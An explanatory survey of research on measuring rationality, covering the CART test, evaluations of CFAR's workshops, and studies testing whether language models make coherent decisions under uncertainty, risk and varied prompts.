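Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak turned this research into a test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which they presented in their book *The Rationality Quotient*. It has 20 subtests and takes up to three hours. Some cover familiar errors, such as base-rate neglect and the Linda error. Others test whether people override a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Other subtests cover financial knowledge, superstition and belief in conspiracy theories.

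According to *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017), a reader's summary of the book, the designers left out some tasks, such as one on unrealistic optimism, because experts still disagreed about the right answers. Several of the subtests they kept also rest on standards that someone could dispute:

| What the subtest measures | How it is scored | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Patience about money | Against interest rates on short-term loans | Someone who can't borrow, or doubts they will be paid later, may have good reason to take the money now |
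| Overconfidence | Average confidence minus the share of correct answers | A set with many trick questions can make sensible people look overconfident |
| Bias towards one's own opinions | How closely ratings of arguments follow earlier opinions | People may hold those opinions because they had already found such arguments convincing |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | Against a list of popular theories | Coherence doesn't settle which theories are false, so the scorer must rely on the evidence |

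Like expected utility theory, the test takes people's goals as given. *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* raises another doubt, that the test may not show how people usually think, which is what its designers want to know. Anyone who has studied probability will recognise what most of the questions are testing, and a person can apply Bayes' rule when a question obviously calls for it but never think of it at the doctor's.

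The designers gave the full test to 350 people in a laboratory and 397 online. They also made a short form with 11 of the subtests, which most people finish in under two hours, according to *Associations among the Subtests*. Scores on the two forms correlate at 0.97.

Stanovich had long argued that intelligence tests miss rationality. But the psychologist Stuart Ritchie (2017), in a review of the book, pointed out that full CART scores correlated at 0.695 with a short set of verbal ability tests. The two therefore share about 48% of their variation (0.695 squared). Ritchie also objected that the designers hadn't shown that the CART predicts anything important that an intelligence test doesn't.

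The correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 for single tasks are compatible with this much higher figure. Suppose each of 20 subtests has a correlation of 0.3 with intelligence and 0.2 with every other subtest. Their total would then have a correlation with intelligence of

(20 × 0.3) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.2) = 6 / √96 ≈ 0.61.

When subtest scores are added up, much of what is specific to each subtest averages out, while what they share with intelligence accumulates. So a person's total score is a good measure of their intelligence, even though their score on any one subtest is a poor measure.

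Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people a different set of tests. One rationality test covered the Linda error, two covered base rates and one covered choosing evidence that could prove a rule false. They used a statistical model to estimate what the tests of each ability had in common, and found a correlation of 0.54 between rationality and intelligence. Only some of the rationality tests seemed to measure a common ability. Rationality also correlated at 0.49 with control of attention, perhaps because people have to hold back a tempting answer while they work out a better one.

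Other studies partly answer Ritchie's objection. Burgoyne and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people who do better on decision-making tests have fewer bad outcomes in life, even after researchers allow for their ability to solve new problems. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues compared eight problems like the bat and ball with eight maths problems of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answer. The problems with tempting wrong answers were better predictors. Kahneman and his co-authors designed the study as a collaboration between people who disagreed.

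A more recent twin study supports Ritchie's side. PsyPost's *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* reports that the study's author, Bates, considers rationality part of general mental ability and would like research on the two to merge. The article adds that larger sets of problems could change the result. Even if the fields merged, anyone trying to reduce a particular error would still need to measure it, because teaching people Bayes' rule probably won't make them more patient with money.

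### Did CFAR's workshops change people?

CFAR has tried to find out whether its own teaching works. Keys (2015), in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, reports on people who attended its four-day workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Before their workshop, 196 people filled in a survey, and 135 of them filled in another about a year later. Keys expresses each change as *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation before the workshop:

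| Measure | Change (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding emotions a help, not a hindrance | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

People also reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before.

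The survey included four tests of reasoning. In one, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Many people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The share who answered correctly rose from 34% before the workshop to 43% afterwards.

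That difference could easily be chance. Keys gave each question to half of the people before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that they couldn't remember the answers, but this left only about 60 people in each group. Reliably detecting a rise from 34% to 43% would take about 450 in each. The other three tests covered overconfidence or underconfidence, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number affect an estimate) and the effect of a question's format. None of them showed a clear bias even before the workshop, so they couldn't show that the workshop had reduced one. The study provides almost no evidence about whether CFAR made people's reasoning more coherent.

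The improvements in people's lives are better supported, but the study had no control group, so they might have happened anyway. Keys checked this in several ways. If people had been improving steadily for other reasons, those who took the second survey later would probably have improved more than those who took it sooner, but they hadn't. Conscientiousness usually rises by a *d* of only about 0.03 a year at this age.

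People who gained nothing might also have skipped the second survey. If everyone who skipped it had stayed the same, the true effects would be 69% as large as the measured ones. For the last two workshops, CFAR kept contacting people until 88% had answered, and the average improvement on a combined measure was the same as in the whole sample.

Another possibility is that people sign up when their lives are going badly and would recover even without a workshop. Keys asked CFAR's staff, who on average thought people arrived at a slightly better time in their lives than usual. This is weak evidence, because the staff were guessing about people they mostly met at the workshops.

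The hardest problem is that participants rated themselves. They reported the largest improvement in their approach to projects, which included thinking ahead about obstacles. CFAR teaches this, so, as Keys acknowledges, participants may have learned to give the approved answer without changing what they do. CFAR was also surveying participants' friends, whose reports would help with this problem.

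CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, which also found an increase in emotional stability. Keys decided against another because it would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and making them wait a year. A waiting list would control for natural improvement and for people signing up at a bad time, but it wouldn't make self-ratings more trustworthy. To avoid relying on self-ratings, researchers need to observe decisions. In a 2019 study, Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues gave 290 graduate students a short training session against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The students' timetables determined whether they took it before or after working on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They didn't know the case tested for bias, and those already trained were less likely to make the biased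 choice.

CFAR later studied its effects on the world by surveying its alumni and interviewing some who seemed to be doing especially valuable work. In its impact report (CFAR, 2017), it admits that it is hard to guess what they would have done without CFAR. In case studies from January 2017, it makes such guesses for alumni who work on threats to humanity's survival. Choosing successful people and asking what helped them can suggest how a workshop might matter, but it can't show how often it does, because it leaves out people who attended and changed nothing.

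In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon says that most of CFAR's material hasn't been tested in randomised trials and that CFAR also believes in acting on intuition. She says about 1,900 people have attended its longer programmes, and she invites newcomers to continue only as long as they can see the benefits. Looking for visible benefits is a reasonable way to test a technique for finishing projects, because people soon notice whether they finish more of them. It works much less well for judgements about rare or distant events, where a person may wait decades to find out whether their credences have improved.

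## How far AI systems fall short: tests and disputes

CFAR asked nobody the same reasoning question twice because people remember their answers. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, doesn't remember earlier sessions unless someone supplies that memory. Researchers can therefore ask it the same question hundreds of times, swapping the options and changing the wording, and compare the answers. This makes contradictions much easier to find in a language model than in a person, though it can be harder to tell whom or what to attribute them to.

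### A question for each axiom

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. These are typical items:

| Axiom | What the model has to choose between | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then the same options in the other order | Choosing differently when the order changes, or refusing to compare |
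| Transitivity | Telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent so that someone dies, or telling a truth that leads to a death, two at a time | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a chance *p* of $30 and otherwise $10, with *p* rising from 0 to 100% | Switching between the options more than once |
| Independence | $30 or $20, then a 67% chance of each with $10 otherwise | Reversing the preference |

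Across model families and sizes, models obeyed the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. When a small open model called Qwen3-4B reasoned before choosing between a gamble and a sure sum, it almost always picked the option with the higher average payoff. Without reasoning, models' choices often hardly depended on the payoffs.

The reasoning models still had some strange preferences. Most of them almost always chose an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over one with an unknown mixture, showing a much stronger aversion to unknown odds than people usually do. The models also named lower prices for selling an object, such as a mug, than for buying it. If a model would pay $8 for a mug and accept $6 for it, a dealer could sell it the mug, buy it back and keep $2. People tend to do the reverse, which may be odd but doesn't expose them to this kind of loss.

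Some of these questions test something other than the axiom they are meant to test. For continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their money, so each question has a right answer and a model may fail through bad arithmetic. That could partly explain why writing out the steps helps. The completeness question can't detect a preferential gap. Thornley's collector, offered the egg and the album, could answer "indifferent" in both orders and pass. To detect the gap, a tester would have to add a dollar to one side and ask again.

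The reasoning a model writes before answering may not determine its answer. In one transcript, a model had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote that an AI can't receive money and that it should therefore reply "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### Checks that need no answer key

Testing each axiom with its own questions can miss a contradiction. Andrews instead proposes checks based on theorems. If a model's answers pass, the theorems guarantee that some coherent credences or some utility function will fit them all. A tester makes up choice problems, collects the model's answers and calculates how far they are from passing.

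Suppose a model forecasting the weather reports credences of 40% for rain in Boston, 50% for rain in New York, 30% for rain in both cities and 70% for rain in at least one. The first two figures should have the same total as the last two, but they add up to 90% and the last two to 100%. A bookmaker could trade tickets with the model that each pay $1 if a claim is true, buying the two single-city tickets for a total of 90 cents and selling the other two for a total of $1. The bookmaker would keep 10 cents whatever the weather. The model's loss, divided by the $4 at stake, is 0.025.

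To test whether a model's preferences are consistent, the tester has it divide a budget between goods at different prices and calculates Afriat's index from its choices. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5, a very old OpenAI model, averaged above 0.997 in a 2023 study, better than people in comparable experiments. The study used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which left little room for inconsistent choices.

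A model could pass both checks and still fail to combine its beliefs and preferences properly. Suppose it can buy tickets that pay $5 if it rains and tickets that pay $5 if it stays dry:

| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | What the model buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2 | $1 | 4 rain, 2 dry |
| $50 | $1 | $2 | 10 rain, 20 dry |

These purchases pass Afriat's test, because the larger set of tickets would have cost $40 at the first prices and the model had only $10. But if an extra dollar is never worth more to someone who is already getting more, no single credence fits both choices. Buying more of the expensive rain tickets with the $10 makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as a dry day, while the choice with the $50 makes sense only if a dry day is at least twice as likely as rain.

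Andrews measures this kind of failure by how much the larger payouts would have to shrink to remove the contradiction. Here they would have to shrink by half, so the penalty is 0.5. He knows of nobody who has run this check on a language model.

He also suggests using the penalties in training, so that a model learns to avoid contradictions without human feedback. He hasn't trained a model this way, but he cites encouraging results from others. In one study, models that made more consistent forecasts also made more accurate ones. In another, rewarding a model for accurate forecasts made it more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency.

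A model could also avoid the preference penalty by spending every budget on apples, much as someone in Choi and colleagues' experiment could get a perfect score by always choosing the red account. Developers would therefore also need to reward good answers, and Andrews presents his penalties as an addition to ordinary training.

### Turning up the randomness

Helzner uses the number α to measure how sensitive a model's choices are to expected utility. He tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. In a typical problem, the model reads its own earlier assessments of two to four insurance claims and picks one claim to send for investigation. The result depends on how many of two investigators agree that the claim deserved investigation. A second set of problems used gambles on urns, some with unknown contents.

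Helzner repeated each test at five settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words. α should therefore fall as the temperature rises, and for GPT-4o it did. On the urn problems, the typical estimate of α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. If two gambles differed by 0.02 in expected utility on Helzner's scale, then by his formula the model would pick the better one about 90% of the time at the lowest temperature and 74% at the highest.

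Claude's estimates showed no clear trend as the temperature rose. For the insurance claims, they were 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55. Temperature may still affect Claude, because Helzner calculates that his test could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 points or more per unit of temperature. GPT-4o's estimates for the same claims fell by about 25 points per unit, so he could easily have missed an equally large effect in Claude.

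He also warns against using α to rank the two models. α describes the whole process in which a model writes assessments, another program turns them into numbers, and the model makes a choice. A model that dislikes unknown odds might also get a high α if the analysis attributed its choices to pessimistic beliefs.

### Preferences inside the scores

Each of Helzner's estimates required about 300 choices. With open models, whose internal workings are public, a tester can sometimes learn as much from a single calculation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has to answer "A" or "B", its probability of choosing A, ignoring other tokens, follows Helzner's formula, with the difference between the two scores replacing the difference in expected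 utility, and 1 divided by the temperature replacing α. Buchanan and Foster (2026) used this formula to study seven open models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They also tested five closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, mostly by asking the same questions many times.

Every question was about investments. For example, portfolio A might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. Buchanan and Foster assume that a model values a portfolio at

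*V* = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. This gives A a value of 5 − 125β and B a value of 12 − 1,044β, so B is better for any β below about 0.0076.

All twelve models were averse to risk, with values of β from about 0.003 to 0.011. They always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and their preferences were rarely circular. However, adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than another on the menu often changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. This doesn't breach von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries.

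Buchanan and Foster also showed that a developer can change a model's attitude to risk. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B), an open model from Meta, towards a β of 0.0045, and measured 0.00456 on menus it hadn't seen in training. For a second version, trained towards 0.0001, they measured about 0.00009. This is good evidence that training can shape a model's preferences about portfolios, but it doesn't show that the model would have the same attitude to risk in medicine or driving.

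### Changing the words and the order

The preferences that models started with were less stable. Buchanan and Foster repeated their tests on the open models with the same numbers in a compact table instead of full sentences. For portfolios A and B above, their fitted formula gives these results:

| Model | Wording | β | More likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | Sentences | 0.0033 | B, 92% |
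| Qwen 3 (14B) | Compact table | 0.0039 | B, 85% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | Sentences | 0.0114 | A, 58% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | Compact table | 0.0043 | B, 59% |

Rewording the question barely changed Qwen's choice but reversed Ministral's. The effect on Llama 3.1 (8B) was even larger, as β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. The twelve models differed by a factor of less than four, so a ranking by risk aversion may depend heavily on how the question is worded.

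The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. Buchanan and Foster asked seven open models each question twice, swapping the positions of the two portfolios the second time. If a model chose the same position both times, it had picked a different portfolio. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better in every respect. It happened in 14% of cases when a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive.

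Each of these choices costs an investor little, because the two portfolios are almost equally good. But if a million people asked a model to choose between two similar funds, the fund in the favoured position could gain a lot of business without being any better.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain themselves first, position had a larger effect in all of them. For Llama, being listed first had been worth about as much as 4.5 percentage points of extra return. With explanations, it was worth about 14 points. This seems to conflict with Tak and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps, since their completeness test also swaps the options. One possible reason is that many of Tak and colleagues' models had been trained to reason, whereas Buchanan and Foster asked ordinary models to explain their choices.

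### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

A model can also choose consistently but do badly because it misjudges its own abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models act as software contractors. Each model received nine offers in a row to write a short program, earning $1 if the program worked and losing $1 if it didn't. Before deciding on each offer, the model stated its chance of success. On average, each model could do half of the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average 50 cents an offer.

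All the models were overconfident. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80%, its expected profit on a contract, based on that estimate, is 60 cents. If its real chance is 50%, it will make nothing on average, even if its decisions follow sensibly from the 80% estimate.

Given their own estimates, the models decided fairly sensibly. Each nearly always accepted an offer when its estimated chance of success was above a threshold and declined when it was below. The threshold could depend on how much the model had earned so far. Barkan and colleagues used the thresholds to work out each model's utility for money. Suppose a model that has earned nothing accepts only if its estimated chance of success is at least 60%. If gaining $1 has a utility of 1, losing $1 must have a utility of −1.5, because (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × −1.5) = 0. By this method, all the models were averse to risk.

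Barkan and colleagues also count the fact that every model's utility rose with money as evidence of rationality. But their formula gives that result for any thresholds between 0 and 1, so no model could have failed this check. The real evidence is that the models kept to their thresholds, but it is weaker than it looks. The models had to write their estimate and then their decision on the same line, so a model may have made its "yes" or "no" match the number it had written.

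Some models learned from failure. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

Barkan and colleagues also gave models longer programming tasks and asked them after every step for a new estimate of their chance of success. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Models that reasoned before answering predicted their own success no better than the others.

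None of the tests so far can show whether a model follows causal or evidential decision theory, because both theories lead to the same choices about urns, portfolios and contracts. Researchers published a set of Newcomb-like questions for language models in 2024, but much more capable models have since replaced the ones available then. A tester could check a current model, without deciding which theory is right, by varying the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem. A model that follows evidential decision theory should switch from taking both boxes to taking one as the accuracy rises, while a model that follows causal decision theory should take both at every level of accuracy.

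### Do larger models have more coherent values?

Bales suggested that training might push AI systems towards maximising expected utility. The best-known evidence of something like this comes from Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models choose between pairs of possible outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could account for the choices. More capable models made choices that fitted a utility function better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop values of their own, which developers should study and control.

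Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes doesn't show that a model would choose consistently in new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. One such "ladder" might run from a river too dirty for fish to one clean enough to drink from. A model that prefers a swimmable river over a new library should also prefer a drinkable river over the library.

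They compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times with the order swapped halfway. A model passes a comparison if it never chooses a higher step less often than a lower one. These are the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model:

| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
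| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved the scores of all three versions, but size didn't reliably help, since Mini beat the larger model both times. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the methods developers use to make small models from large ones may make the small models more coherent.

The test is strict enough that a model fails the comparison by one answer if it chooses the swimmable river 10 times out of 20 and the drinkable one 9 times. The test can also be too easy, because a model that always picked the first option would choose every step exactly half the time and pass. Ajayi and colleagues use other measures of the overall trend to help with both problems.

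It is harder to be sure that each step is an improvement. One AI model wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and another model, GPT-5.5, then helped decide which to keep. A model with unusual but consistent values might rank the steps differently and get a low score, so to that extent the test does have an answer key.

Both sets of results can be right, because more capable models may have preferences that fit a utility function better on a fixed list of outcomes, yet not keep to those preferences when someone changes an outcome slightly. The ladders are the more relevant test for predicting what a model will do in a new situation, and their results so far are not reassuring.

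### A model, a prompt or a persona

A language model can answer as a cautious banker in one conversation and a reckless gambler in the next. If a tester mixed the two sets of answers, they would look incoherent even if each character was consistent. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions. He still counts it as a contradiction if a model in one role values the same bet differently when the tester rewords it.

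Giving a model a fixed role may not be enough to make its choices consistent. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which a role such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" made a model's choices between goods substantially less consistent. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Telling it to pretend to feel emotions also made its choices slightly less consistent with the axioms, and the effect grew as the instruction became stronger.

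The model given the fear prompt may not have made a mistake. In its written reasoning, it noted that the user wanted it to act afraid, and it tried to do so. An actor playing a coward can refuse every bet without being irrational. Tak and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity directly, without mentioning fear in the prompt. This also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more often when the payoff was better.

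Which of a model's roles a test should cover depends on who would lose if they contradicted each other. Suppose a company uses one model both as a forecaster, which puts the chance of rain at 30%, and as a safety officer, which puts it at 50%. Each role could be coherent on its own. But if both can trade for the company, someone could buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from the forecaster for 30 cents and sell it to the safety officer for 50 cents. The company would lose 20 cents whatever the weather, so it needs a test that covers both roles. Someone who uses only the forecaster doesn't need to test the safety officer too.

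A result from one set-up may not apply to another. Buchanan and Foster's main results describe what a model chooses when it must answer at once, while an investment adviser built on the same model might reason for several minutes and look up prices. Finding out whether the adviser is consistent requires testing the whole adviser, including its instructions and tools.

### Scoring against the best people

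Another approach ignores consistency and compares a model with experts at the same job. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this for AI research in *TasteVal*. Each of their eight tasks set a research problem, and the model had to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

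The score compares how much computing the best expert and the model needed for their experiments. If the expert needed 40 hours of experiments on a given machine to reach a result and the model needed 20, the model would score 2. Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

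This kind of score avoids some of the problems with measuring distance from an ideal, because nobody needs to know what a perfect researcher would do, and a score above 1 has a clear meaning. But the standard depends on which experts took part. Each task had only a few, so one stronger expert could have lowered every model's score.

The test also doesn't measure whether a model's preferences are coherent, because it supplies the goal. A model could run experiments more efficiently than any of the experts and still, when comparing three research problems in pairs, judge the first more worth solving than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first.

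In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to choosing between research projects. They asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree on 77%. With so few pairs, the model's result is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The test also treats the researchers' opinions as correct, so a model that disagreed because it saw a flaw they had all missed would score lower.
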